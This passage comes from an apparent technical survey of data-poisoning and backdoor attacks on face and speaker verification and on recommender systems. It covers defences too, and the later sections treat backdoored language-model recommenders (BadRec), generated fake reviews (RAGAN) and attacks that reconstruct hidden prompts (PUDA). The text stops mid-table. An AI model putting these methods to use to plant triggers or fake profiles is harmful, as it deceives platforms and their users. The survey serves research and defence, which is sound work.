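Poisoning is harder for an attacker who cannot relabel fakes as live. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) embedded the features of a chosen fake in pictures of live people, with hardly any visible change, so that the trained system would accept that fake. The labels remained correct. The attack succeeded every time in two of the tests, but only when poisoned pictures replaced 50 or 60 percent of the live ones. In a third test, it succeeded 43 percent of the time with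 80 percent replaced. Le Roux and colleagues, who could change labels, needed a poisoning rate of only 10 percent.

### Matching people who did not cooperate

The attack would be far more dangerous if it needed no accomplice and a trigger could match the ordinary templates of many users. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one such attack on face recognition, called Master Key. The attacker controlled the training of a Siamese network, which takes two pictures and determines directly whether they show the same person. Such a network can learn to output a match whenever one of the pictures shows the attacker's face. With a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the attack succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts, while accuracy on ordinary data was 94 percent.

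A system that compares embeddings is harder to attack in this way, because one embedding cannot be close to many others that are far apart from each other. Suppose the embeddings of different people were all at right angles, and the system accepted any cosine of at least 0.5. The squares of the cosines between a trigger's embedding and those of all the people add up to at most 1, and each match contributes at least 0.5² = 0.25, so a single trigger could match at most 4 people.

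Real embeddings are less regular, but the results of Le Roux and colleagues support the same conclusion. Triggers meant to match many uninvolved people succeeded in at most 15.2 percent of attempts, even when the attacker could change the training loss. The highest rates came from the networks that had trained least successfully. The networks poisoned with shuffled labels were still dangerous, because they matched two different people in 95.5 to 100 percent of cases when both wore the trigger.

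### Smaller doses and real objects

In most of their tests on embedding networks, Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the pictures. For one network, with a small patch as the trigger, they gradually lowered this rate. The attack succeeded at least 99.5 percent of the time at a rate of 0.05 percent, or one picture in 2,000. At 0.01 percent it failed, with success rates of 0.4 to 4.2 percent.

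Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to the way the network was trained, in batches of 1,024 pictures with its parameters adjusted after each batch. A poisoning rate of 0.05 percent puts a poisoned picture in roughly every second batch, while 0.01 percent puts one in roughly every tenth, which apparently gives the network time to forget the trigger. They therefore recommend large datasets with many people and a limit on the number of pictures per person. In a dataset of a million pictures, a limit of 100 would keep each label to at most 0.01 percent of the dataset.

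Physical tests gave mixed results. A printed trigger that made the detector report a false face had a survival rate above 95 percent when the accomplice and the attacker used the same pattern. The trigger for misplacing the eyes and mouth was unreliable, because the detector kept switching between the correct and false positions. Le Roux and colleagues did not calculate a survival rate for it.

They also poisoned an embedding network to respond to an ordinary sticky note and photographed ten people with it over two days. The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time with digitally added notes. With real notes, it succeeded about 70 percent of the time when the photos were from the same day and about 20 percent when they were from different days, probably because the lighting changed. The lower figure is more relevant because an attacker would usually arrive some time after the accomplice had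 enrolled.

### Removing the poisoned identity during training

A network learns a trigger more easily than a face, and a developer can use this to find the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that networks trained from scratch learned to match faces carrying the trigger sooner than they learned to recognise ordinary people. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, measures how well the network recognises each person in the training data. After every 500 batches, it removes the person the network recognises best, until it has removed ten people.

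In tests on five types of network, this defence removed the poisoned identity early, and the attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. It also removed at least nine harmless identities out of thousands, which had little effect on accuracy. But the defence has to run during training, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished network. An attacker might also avoid it by spreading the poison over more than ten identities or by choosing a trigger that the network learns more slowly, and the published tests cover neither case.

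### Voices and the problem of many triggers

Speaker verification works much like face verification, with recordings in place of pictures. In *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) first tried adding the same sound to recordings of every speaker in the training data, so that the sound would match everyone. This makes the training contradictory, because the network must place the sound close to all the speakers while keeping the speakers apart. In three of four tests, the attack succeeded at most 2.5 percent of the time. In the fourth it succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, but the system's equal error rate rose from 12.0 to 21.1 percent.

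Zhai and colleagues then divided the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own faint tone as a trigger. They added the tones to 15 percent of the training data. A new user's voice is likely to resemble one of the groups, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn. At least one tone worked for 45.0 to 63.5 percent of enrolments, while the equal error rate rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

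Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, object that each tone requires a separate login attempt, up to 25 in some versions of the attack. Suppose exactly one of the 20 tones works for each vulnerable user, and the service blocks the account after three attempts. An attacker who picks three tones at random would then succeed against 15 percent of vulnerable users, which would reduce the best success rate from 63.5 to about 9.5 percent. Fortier and colleagues also report that the method did not work on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers, whereas Zhai and colleagues had used datasets with 500 and 630.

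Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, had already tried to solve the problem with a single spoken trigger. (The attack is unrelated to Master Key for faces.) They calculate the embedding e that is closest on average to the training speakers:

choose e to minimise the average of ‖e − cⱼ‖

where cⱼ is the average embedding of speaker j. They generate speech with this "average" voice and add it to the training recordings under every speaker's label. The instructions to the network still conflict, but less severely, because the trigger starts out as close to all the speakers as possible. The attacker calculates it on a substitute network and needs no recording of the victim.

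Guo and colleagues poisoned six pretrained networks at a rate of 15 percent and tested the trigger on 310 speakers who were absent from the training data. Under one common training loss, the success rates ranged from 72.4 to 100 percent. Before poisoning, two of the networks accepted the trigger for 52.2 and 64.1 percent of speakers, so part of the result comes from the average voice rather than the poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the attack still succeeded more than 40 percent of the time on three of the four networks tested, but on the fourth it failed completely at poisoning rates below 9 percent.

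The researchers tested the attack over the air by playing the trigger through a loudspeaker and recording it with a phone up to a metre away. Success rates were mostly above 80 percent. They also sent the trigger through a telephone call to the verification network, having prepared the poison to imitate the distortion of a phone line. The paper gives the telephone success rate as 80 percent in one passage and as an average of over 60 percent in another. The tests did not involve a bank or any other working telephone service.

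These rates also depend on a fixed threshold, since Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a success. In one of their tests, the average similarity between the trigger and 921 speakers was 0.92. Two voices that each have a similarity of 0.92 to the trigger must have a similarity of at least 0.69 to each other, so the poisoned network apparently moved the speakers closer together. An operator who adjusted the threshold for this network might block some of the attacks.

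Fortier and colleagues chose a specific victim, found the training speaker who sounded most like them, and linked a clicking sound to that speaker's label. On the 20 most similar pairs of victim and training speaker, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.98, several attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, though others failed. With less similar pairs, success rates were mostly below 20 percent. For most enrolled users, the closest training speaker had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. The attacker also needs a recording of the victim to find a match.

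Poisoned recordings may be detectable in the training data. One standard defence looks for samples that form a separate group in the network's activity. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it found all of the poisoned recordings in the 20-tone attack but only 8 to 28 percent of those with the average voice. They propose removing every recording whose embedding is very close to the average for the whole dataset. In a test with 2,500 genuine and 50 poisoned recordings, this removed all of the poisoned recordings and none of the genuine ones. An attacker who expected this check could move the trigger away from the average, but it would then presumably match fewer people.

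### Comparing two networks

A buyer of a finished network cannot inspect its training data, but can compare its embeddings with those of another network. Unnervik and colleagues do this for each new picture. Two networks use different coordinates for their embeddings, so a simple translation has to come first:

translated embedding = W e₁ + c

Here e₁ is the first network's embedding, and W and c are learned from ordinary, unlabelled face pictures. The system then calculates the cosine between the translated embedding and the second network's embedding of the same picture. For an ordinary picture, the two should be similar. If a trigger makes the first network's embedding match the victim while the second network's still matches the impostor, the cosine falls and the system can refuse the picture.

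The method requires no knowledge of the trigger and no access to either network's parameters. Unnervik and colleagues report that it can detect backdoors even when both networks have one. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both to escape detection. But Le Roux and colleagues say the method requires at least one clean network. They expect it to also work against the accomplice attack but did not test this.

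Unnervik and colleagues studied a narrower backdoor, in which one specific impostor with the trigger matches one specific victim. This backdoor was not always easy to plant. A large digital trigger worked 98.7 percent of the time on average, but a small one averaged 39.4 percent and varied greatly between networks. Running two networks also adds computation to every login, which matters on a small device.

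### Searching for a physical trigger

Raj and colleagues look for the trigger itself, without any poisoned pictures. Their search has two steps. For each person t on the network's list, it first calculates a change v that makes pictures of other people look like t to the network:

choose v to minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ TV(v) + λ₂ ‖v‖₁

The first term measures how far the network is from outputting t. TV(v) is large if the change has many sharp edges, and the last term keeps the change small. The weights of these two terms are λ₁ and λ₂. The result is usually a smudge that no one could wear. The second step takes pictures of hats, sunglasses and other accessories, places each one where it best resembles the smudge, and measures how often it makes the network output t.

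Raj and colleagues tested this method on 50 networks, each with a backdoor for a different accessory. The method ranked an accessory of the right type and colour among its top five results in 74 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for a search that tried every accessory in many positions. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the figures were 68 and 38 percent. For triggers made of two accessories, they fell to 20 percent and zero. Even so, the combinations the method found activated the backdoor 89 percent of the time on average, so a defender could have noticed that something was wrong.

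The search was much less reliable for detecting whether a network had a backdoor at all. At one setting it flagged 94 percent of the poisoned networks but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses, where a harmless accessory changes the network's output.

All of these tests used closed-set networks. The first step needs a list of possible answers, which an open-set network no longer has after its developers discard the final layer. To look for the all-to-one backdoor, a defender would instead have to search for an accessory that makes different people match one another.

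## How do fake accounts change what a recommender shows?

An attacker can change a recommender's training data without breaking into the platform, by opening accounts and clicking, buying or rating. Honest users supply training data in the same way, so the platform cannot block these actions for everyone.

In a rarer attack, called profile pollution, the attacker changes the recorded history of real users instead of creating fake profiles. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* that this relies on a web security flaw that lets an attacker send requests from a victim's browser, which is hard to do on a large scale.

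### Promoting, demoting and degrading

Most attackers in this literature want to promote an item, such as their own product, or demote one, such as a competitor's. Mobasher and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *Attacking recommender systems* (2007), call these push and nuke attacks. Others want to make all recommendations worse. According to Wang and colleagues, individual sellers typically carry out the attacks on single items, while rival platforms are often responsible for attacks on a whole service.

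Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, express these aims as quantities for the attacker to maximise. Let r̄ be the rating that the system would predict without the attack and r̂ the rating that it predicts afterwards:

degrade the service: Σ (r̂ − r̄)², summed over all empty cells of the user-item matrix

promote or demote items: Σ w · r̂, summed over all users and the chosen items

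The weight w is positive for an item the attacker wants to promote and negative for one they want to demote. The first sum grows whenever a prediction changes, in either direction. An attacker can also maximise the second sum minus a multiple of the first, which promotes an item while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible.

*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) adds another aim, which is to make a recommender less fair.

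### How fifty accounts can link two items

Many shops show a list of similar items next to each product. One way to build the list is to compare items by the users who chose them, using the cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (users who chose both) / √(users who chose a × users who chose b)

Suppose 1,000 people have chosen a popular item, 10 have chosen the attacker's target item, and nobody has chosen both. Of the 100 people who chose a rival item, 30 also chose the popular one. The attacker creates 50 fake profiles that choose both the popular item and the target.

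| Similarity to the popular item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target item | 0/√(10 × 1,000) = 0 | 50/√(60 × 1,050) ≈ 0.20 |
| Rival item | 30/√(100 × 1,000) ≈ 0.095 | 30/√(100 × 1,050) ≈ 0.093 |

If the shop has room for only one similar item, the target takes the rival's place, and the 1,000 genuine users of the popular item may now see the target. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can demote an item in this way, by promoting others. This is the obvious method in a system that records only clicks or purchases, because a fake profile there cannot record dislike.

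Fewer than 50 profiles would be enough. With k fake profiles, the target overtakes the rival when

k/√(10 + k) > 30/√100 = 3

The two sides are equal at k = 15, so 16 profiles suffice. The number of profiles needed depends on how many genuine users the target has and how strong the rival is. The number of users of the popular item cancels out, and the size of the platform has no effect. If 1,000 people with no interest in the popular item had already chosen the target, the attacker would need 100 profiles.

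### Profiles filled by a rule

The textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* divide a fake profile into the target item, a few specially selected items, some filler items and the many items left unrated. Filler items make the profile look ordinary and connect it to real users. The early attacks differ mainly in how they fill these parts.

Lam and Riedl, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), studied random and average attacks. In both, a fake account gives the target item the highest rating and also rates randomly chosen filler items. The filler ratings vary around the platform's overall average rating in a random attack, and around each item's own average in an average attack. Profiles in an average attack agree better with real users, but the attacker needs to know each item's average rating.

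A bandwagon attack adds popular items to each fake profile. Many real users have chosen these items, so the fake profiles resemble those of more users. The attacker needs to know only which items are popular, and this information is often public.

These rules don't depend on how the recommender learns, so a profile that works well against one system may achieve little against another. The attacker also cannot tell which filler items helped.

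### Calculating the profiles

Later attacks apply the bilevel problem to recommenders. The attacker looks for the fake profiles that best serve the goal once the platform has trained on them. Let X be the real users' data, X̂ the fake profiles and θ the recommender's parameters:

choose X̂ to minimise A(θ\*), where θ\* = the parameters that minimise L(X, θ) + L(X̂, θ)

L again measures the training error, but A is now small when the attack has succeeded. The attacker can usually add at most m profiles, each containing the target item and up to n filler items.

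The hit ratio is a poor choice for A, because it stays the same when an item rises from 200th to 11th place in a user's ranking and then jumps when it enters the top ten. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, use a smooth substitute:

A = −Σ log( e^(r_ut) / Σ e^(r_ui) )

The outer sum runs over all users u and the inner sum over all items i. The score r_ut is the system's prediction for user u and target t. If a user has a score of 1 for each of three items, including the target, the target's share in the brackets is 1/3 and the user adds 1.10 to A. If the target's score rises to 3, its share rises to 0.79 and the user adds only 0.24.

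With 131 profiles and 14,000 items, there are about 2^1,800,000 possible sets of profiles, which is too many to test. The attacker instead starts with arbitrary profiles, trains a copy of the recommender, calculates how a small change to each fake entry would affect A, adjusts the entries accordingly and repeats.

Li and colleagues did this for matrix factorisation. The calculation is easiest to follow if every embedding is a single number. Let x be the number for a real user, z the number for the fake user and λ a constant that keeps the embeddings small. If the fake user's rating of an item rises by 1, that item's number changes by

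z / (λ + Σx² + z²)

where the sum runs over the real users who rated the item. If all these numbers are 1, an item with 10 genuine ratings moves by 1/12, or 0.083, and one with 1,000 genuine ratings moves by 1/1,002, or 0.001. As in the cosine example, genuine ratings hold an item in place.

In tests on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the calculated profiles changed predictions more than profiles with random items and ratings did. The strongest version of the attack picked films at random, so a simple statistical test could tell its profiles from real ones. Li and colleagues therefore designed a second version that imitates real users' choices but is slightly less effective.

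### Aiming at the recommendation list

Raising an item's predicted rating helps the attacker only if the item enters the list that users see. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) therefore compare the target item's predicted rating with those of the items already in each user's top ten. They also concentrate on the 400 real users whose ratings most influence the predictions for the target item.

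The attacker could in principle find these users by deleting each rating in turn and retraining the recommender each time. An influence function estimates the effect of each deletion without retraining, using the slope and curvature of the training error around the trained parameters. The attacker adds up the estimated effects of each user's ratings and picks the 400 users with the highest totals.

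Fang and colleagues tested this on 11,534 users of the review site Yelp. The table shows the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. Without an attack, the share was 0.15 percent.

| Attack | 0.3% (35 profiles) | 0.5% (58) | 1% (115) | 5% (577) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, random items | 2.2% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
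| Fang and colleagues, 400 random users | 2.6% | 16.5% | 41.7% | 65.3% |
| Fang and colleagues, all users | 6.2% | 23.0% | 43.2% | 68.1% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |

Choosing influential users worked much better than choosing random ones at low poisoning rates, but hardly better than using everyone. At poisoning rates of 1 percent or more, all the attacks gave similar results.

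### Attacks on deep recommenders

Newer recommenders often pass the embeddings through a neural network instead of just multiplying them. Retraining such a network after every small change to a fake profile would take too long. Huang and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from a recommender that has already been corrupted:

1. The attacker adds a fake user who has given the target the top rating, and trains a copy of the recommender.
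2. The attacker trains the copy further, with an extra term that pushes the target into real users' lists.
3. The copy predicts which other items the fake user would like, and the attacker uses the highest-ranked ones as filler items.
4. The attacker makes these items less likely to appear in later profiles, so that the target becomes linked to a wide range of items.

The third step relies on a trained recommender's tendency to predict high scores for items a user has chosen. If a corrupted recommender predicts high scores for certain items when given the fake user, a profile containing those items should push an uncorrupted recommender towards the same corrupted state.

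Huang and colleagues tested this on NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The table shows how many real users had the target item in their top ten recommendations when the attacker added 5 percent fake profiles. Last.fm is a music service, and the two MovieLens datasets contain about 100,000 and one million ratings.

| Dataset and target | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
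|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, any item | 0.25% | 0.78% | 0.81% | 0.90% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular item | 0% | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 2.06% |
| Last.fm, any item | 0.24% | 2.16% | 1.76% | 2.10% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, unpopular item | 0.03% | 1.18% | 0.94% | 1.18% | 1.61% |
| MovieLens-1M, any item | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular item | 0% | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.60% |

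The new attack was always the strongest, but random profiles came close on Last.fm when the target could be any item. In a further test where the fake profiles did not automatically include the target, the three older attacks had practically no effect.

At the same 5 percent poisoning rate, Fang and colleagues reached 68 percent of users and Huang and colleagues reached at most 2.4 percent. The number of genuine ratings per item probably explains part of the difference. The average item in the Yelp data has 20, so the attacker's 577 fake ratings far outnumber them. In MovieLens-100K, the average film has about 59 genuine ratings and the attacker adds only 47. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the unpopular films had fewer than 6 ratings each and still reached only 2.06 percent of users. The two teams also attacked different kinds of recommender. It is hard to judge an attack's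 strength from its poisoning rate without also knowing how many people had already chosen the target.

### A missing part of the calculation

Tang and colleagues found an error of omission in the earlier calculated attacks, including those by Li and by Fang. A fake entry can affect the attacker's goal A in two ways, and the full gradient adds them up:

total effect of X̂ on A = direct effect + (effect of θ\* on A) × (effect of X̂ on θ\*)

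The earlier attacks calculated only the direct effect of the fake profiles on the recommender's predictions. They held the users' embeddings fixed, ignoring how training on the fake profiles would change them. In many recommenders, the direct effect is zero because the system calculates its predictions from the embeddings alone, so the fake data affects predictions only by changing the embeddings during training.

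To calculate the second part exactly, the attacker must trace each fake entry's effect back through every training step, which takes time and memory in proportion to the number of steps. Tang and colleagues suggest tracing back through only the last few steps. In a test on artificial data with 900 real and 100 fake users, tracing all 100 steps brought the target into the top ten for 56.8 percent of users, while tracing about 5 percent of the steps did so for 36.8 percent.

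They then tested how well attacks transfer from the attacker's own model, the surrogate, to a different recommender. The data came from Gowalla, a service on which 13,100 people had recorded visits to 14,000 places. The attacker added 131 fake profiles, equal to 1 percent of the real users, to promote a set of five places. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and visits. The table shows how many users had at least one of the five places in their top 50 recommendations. Popular places are the 5 percent with the most visits, and obscure ones are in the bottom half.

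| Attacked recommender | Popular, before | Popular, after | Obscure, before | Obscure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as surrogate) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| ItemAE (neural network) | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| NeuMF (neural network) | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE (neural network) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| CML (distances between embeddings) | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
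| ItemCF (similarity between items) | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

The attack transferred to every recommender, and for popular places it worked better on three of them than on the surrogate's own type. The largest rise was on ItemCF, which compares items by their shared users, as in the cosine example. In 2007, Mobasher and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that such systems might be considerably more robust than those that compare users. Attacks that Tang and colleagues calculated on other surrogates did transfer less well to ItemCF.

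How much the correction helped also depended on the surrogate. With WRMF, the corrected calculation produced much more effective profiles than the older one in most cases. With ItemAE, the correction did not usually improve the attack on other recommenders.

Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote, whereas Huang and colleagues found that obscure items gained more. The findings differ mostly because the two groups measure the gain differently. On WRMF, the hit ratio rose by 3.9 percentage points for popular places and by only 1.8 points for obscure ones, but the rise for obscure places was a 37-fold increase. The formula for matrix factorisation shows that fake profiles move an obscure item more easily, but the item starts much farther from the top of the list.

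### Reaching users through a bridging item

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. They say that earlier attacks needed a poisoning rate of at least 1 percent to have a noticeable effect, which means 10,000 fake accounts on a platform with a million users. However, Fang and colleagues had reached 6.4 percent of Yelp users with a rate of 0.3 percent when they knew everything about the recommender.

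IndirectAD promotes a target item by pairing it with one that the intended audience would accept more readily, because promoting an item that does not fit people's tastes takes many fake profiles. The attacker promotes the more acceptable item and puts the target into the same profiles. The recommender learns to associate the two, so the target gains from the other item's appeal. Mao and colleagues call this other item a "trigger item", after the triggers in backdoor attacks. Unlike with an ordinary trigger, the attacker does not have to present it after training.

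The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on part of the platform's data.
2. For each candidate item, the attacker carries out one round of optimisation to promote it. The item for which A falls the most becomes the bridging item.
3. The attacker creates fake profiles with random choices and adds both the bridging item and the target.
4. The attacker adjusts the profiles over 50 rounds, retraining the surrogate each time, to minimise αA(target) + (1 − α)A(bridging item).

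The number α sets the balance between the two items. Mao and colleagues used 0.5, but varying it from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. The second step is slow if every item is a candidate, taking about 3.4 hours for a dataset with 20,679 books. Searching only the 500 most popular books took about 8 minutes and preserved 95.5 percent of the effect.

Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on book and art supply purchases from Amazon, games from the platform Steam, and film ratings from MovieLens-1M. They calculated the profiles with WRMF on half of each dataset, then attacked WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE models trained on the full datasets. The poisoning rates refer to the half that the attacker saw. Each cell shows the share of the intended audience whose top 20 recommendations included the target without an attack, with the attack by Tang and colleagues, and with IndirectAD, in that order.

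| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Fake profiles | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.1% | 10 | 0 / 0 / 1.14% | 0 / 0 / 0.76% | 0 / 0.10 / 0.76% |
| Books | 0.05% | 5 | 0 / 0 / 0.38% | 0 / 0 / 0.10% | 0 / 0 / 0.48% |
| Arts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.73% | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.11% | 0.05 / 0.06 / 0.78% |
| Arts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.03% | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02% | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.17% |
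| Steam | 0.1% | 15 | 0 / 0.12 / 0.83% | 0 / 0 / 0.94% | 0 / 0.12 / 0.94% |
| Steam | 0.05% | 7 | 0 / 0 / 0.83% | 0 / 0.12 / 0.24% | 0 / 0 / 0.12% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36 / 5.57 / 6.51% | 5.78 / 5.36 / 6.20% | 6.41 / 6.41 / 6.72% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82 / 5.36 / 6.20% | 5.57 / 5.57 / 5.99% | 7.04 / 6.72 / 7.25% |

IndirectAD had the highest hit ratio in all 24 comparisons. The paper's text lists ItemAE on MovieLens-1M as an exception, but the published figures do not show one. The profiles also transferred well between models. On Books, five profiles calculated with WRMF had a larger effect on Mult-VAE than on WRMF itself.

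The effects are small in absolute terms. The percentages for Books are all multiples of 0.0952, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 users. If so, ten fake profiles brought the book to 12 people and five profiles brought it to 4. On MovieLens-1M, chance could account for some of the gains. Two WRMF models trained without any attack differed by 0.46 percentage points, more than the 0.38 points a single fake profile added.

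IndirectAD's lead over the older attack is also less certain than it appears from the zeros in the table. Mao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Books and WRMF with a randomly selected audience. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the older attack reached 0.31 percent of users and IndirectAD reached 0.74 percent. At 0.05 percent, the older attack reached 0.15 percent and IndirectAD 0.19 percent, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

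The audience matters because the bridging item has to appeal to it. The Books results in the table are for users with similar histories. When Mao and colleagues instead targeted a random third of all users, the hit ratio on WRMF fell from 1.14 to 0.40 percent with ten profiles, and from 0.38 to 0.01 percent with five. For the similar users, simply choosing the bridging item that they ranked highest compared with other users lowered the hit ratio with ten profiles from 1.14 to 0.53 percent.

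Mao and colleagues caution that public datasets do not show how the attack would perform on a large commercial platform, where the attacker would also face registration costs and fraud detection. The poisoning rate alone also does not determine how many accounts the attacker would need there. In the cosine example, the number depended on the target's genuine users and its rivals, both of which may be larger on a bigger platform.

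### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | Knowledge of users' data | Knowledge of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Typical ratings on the platform | None |
| Average | Average rating of each filler item | None |
| Bandwagon | Which items are popular | None |
| Li and colleagues | All ratings | Algorithm and settings |
| Fang and colleagues | All ratings, or some of them | Uses matrix factorisation |
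| Huang and colleagues | All ratings, or some of them | Type of neural network |
| Tang and colleagues | All or part of the data | None |
| Mao and colleagues | Part of the data | None |

An attacker can often obtain the data more easily than the model. Tang and colleagues point out that product reviews on Amazon and follower lists on Twitter are public, so an attacker can collect them automatically. A partial copy of the data may be enough. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 30 percent of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio fell only from 0.99 to 0.92 percent.

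Their test of transfer was less demanding, because the attacker's model differed from the real one only in its number of layers. Tang and Mao each tested transfer between quite different kinds of recommender, but the attacker's data always came from the same platform as the target's. Mao and colleagues expect the attack to weaken if the attacker has to use data from an unrelated platform, but they did not test this.

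## What changes when a recommender reads text or trains on users' devices?

In the attacks described so far, the fake profiles contain only ratings or clicks, and the platform's servers do all the training. Some newer recommenders also learn from descriptions, reviews and pictures that sellers and customers supply. Others train partly on users' phones, which lets a malicious user tamper with the training calculation.

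### Edits that act at once and edits that enter training

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building a recommender with a language model. The model can read a list of a user's past purchases and recommend the next item itself, or it can turn item descriptions into embeddings for a conventional recommender. ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon all use language models in recommendation.

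In both designs, a seller can influence the result by editing a product's description. One attack adds a sentence claiming that most customers choose the product. This is evasion if the model is already trained, but it becomes poisoning if the platform later trains on the new text. Attacks on recommenders that keep a written memory fall between the two. Wang and colleagues cite the DrunkAgent attack, in which an item's text corrupts this memory, so the bias persists even though the model's parameters don't change.

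A backdoor needs both kinds of edit. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes an attack called BadRec. The attacker adds a trigger to several item titles and creates fake users who always choose those items next. The model learns to recommend anything with the trigger, whatever the user's history. A seller can then get a product recommended just by putting the trigger in its title. Ning and colleagues suggest that a dishonest employee could plant the backdoor and sell the trigger to merchants.

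When 1 percent of its training examples were poisoned, the recommender LLaRA chose the item with the trigger in 96 to 100 percent of tests on music, film and game data. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly fell. But the item was already on the list of candidates in every test, so the results do not show that a trigger could get an obscure product onto that list. As a defence, Ning and colleagues train a language model to spot out-of-place text in titles, using triggers that a second model generates.

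### Fake profiles with written reviews

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGAN, an attack that adds generated reviews to fake profiles. RAGAN first imitates the rating patterns of real users with similar interests and gives the target item the top rating. For each rating, it then finds real reviews with the same number of stars for similar-looking products. A language model uses these as examples to write a new review in a randomly chosen style.

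RAGAN uses two other networks to improve its fake profiles. One is a substitute recommender that takes reviews as input and measures how much the target item gains. The other is trained to distinguish fake profiles from real ones, and RAGAN learns to produce profiles that this network classifies as real.

The table shows how many users had the target item in their top ten recommendations when the attacker added 3 percent fake profiles. WRMF and LightGCN use only ratings, while DeepCoNN also uses reviews. R-Trojan is an earlier attack by the same group that used the older model GPT-2 to generate its reviews.

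| Dataset and recommender | Random profiles | Huang, Mu and colleagues | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments, WRMF | 26.5% | 43.8% | 55.3% | 63.1% |
| Musical instruments, LightGCN | 6.0% | 15.1% | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Musical instruments, DeepCoNN | – | – | 39.9% | 56.2% |
| Yelp, WRMF | 9.4% | 12.8% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 1.4% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 13.1% |
| Yelp, DeepCoNN | – | – | 20.0% | 26.0% |

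RAGAN also beat seven other attacks, even on WRMF and LightGCN, which do not use reviews. The fake reviews can help on those two systems only indirectly, by improving the substitute recommender's feedback on which ratings to choose. When Yang and colleagues removed the example reviews from the language model's instructions, the hit ratio for musical instruments fell from 63.1 to 55.8 percent on WRMF and from 56.2 to 40.6 percent on DeepCoNN. They did not test RAGAN's ratings without any reviews, so it is unclear how much the text adds on DeepCoNN.

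The high percentages are also partly due to the small datasets. The average musical instrument has about 11 genuine reviews, and the attacker adds about 43. Even so, about seven fake profiles were enough to reach 33 percent of DeepCoNN's users. Giving the attacker only half of the data reduced the hit ratio on WRMF from 63.1 to 57.8 percent.

Yang and colleagues used a statistical measure of how predictable the wording was, rather than human readers, to judge how natural the reviews looked. They compared fake and real profiles using the same detector that RAGAN had learned to fool.

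### When the attacker does not know the prompt

A recommender built on a language model also has a prompt, the hidden instructions that the platform gives the model along with the user's history. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume that the attacker knows neither the prompt nor the model. The attacker can see 20 percent of the users' interactions and send the recommender a limited number of queries. Their attack, PUDA, has four steps:

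1. A language model proposes possible prompts, then repeatedly combines and changes the ones that best reproduce users' known choices.
2. The attacker trains a small substitute recommender with the best prompt, using the observed data and the real system's answers to queries.
3. A language model rewrites the target item's title to resemble titles that the substitute often recommends, while keeping the product recognisable.
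4. The attacker builds fake histories that combine the target with popular items and items the substitute recommends, choosing each next item so that the history resembles real behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues promoted five of the least popular items in each of three datasets, with fake users numbering 2 percent of the real ones. The platform trained on the edited titles, so the text-only attacks in the table also count as poisoning. The table gives hit ratios for the top 50 recommendations.

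| Attack | Beauty products | Goodreads (books) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
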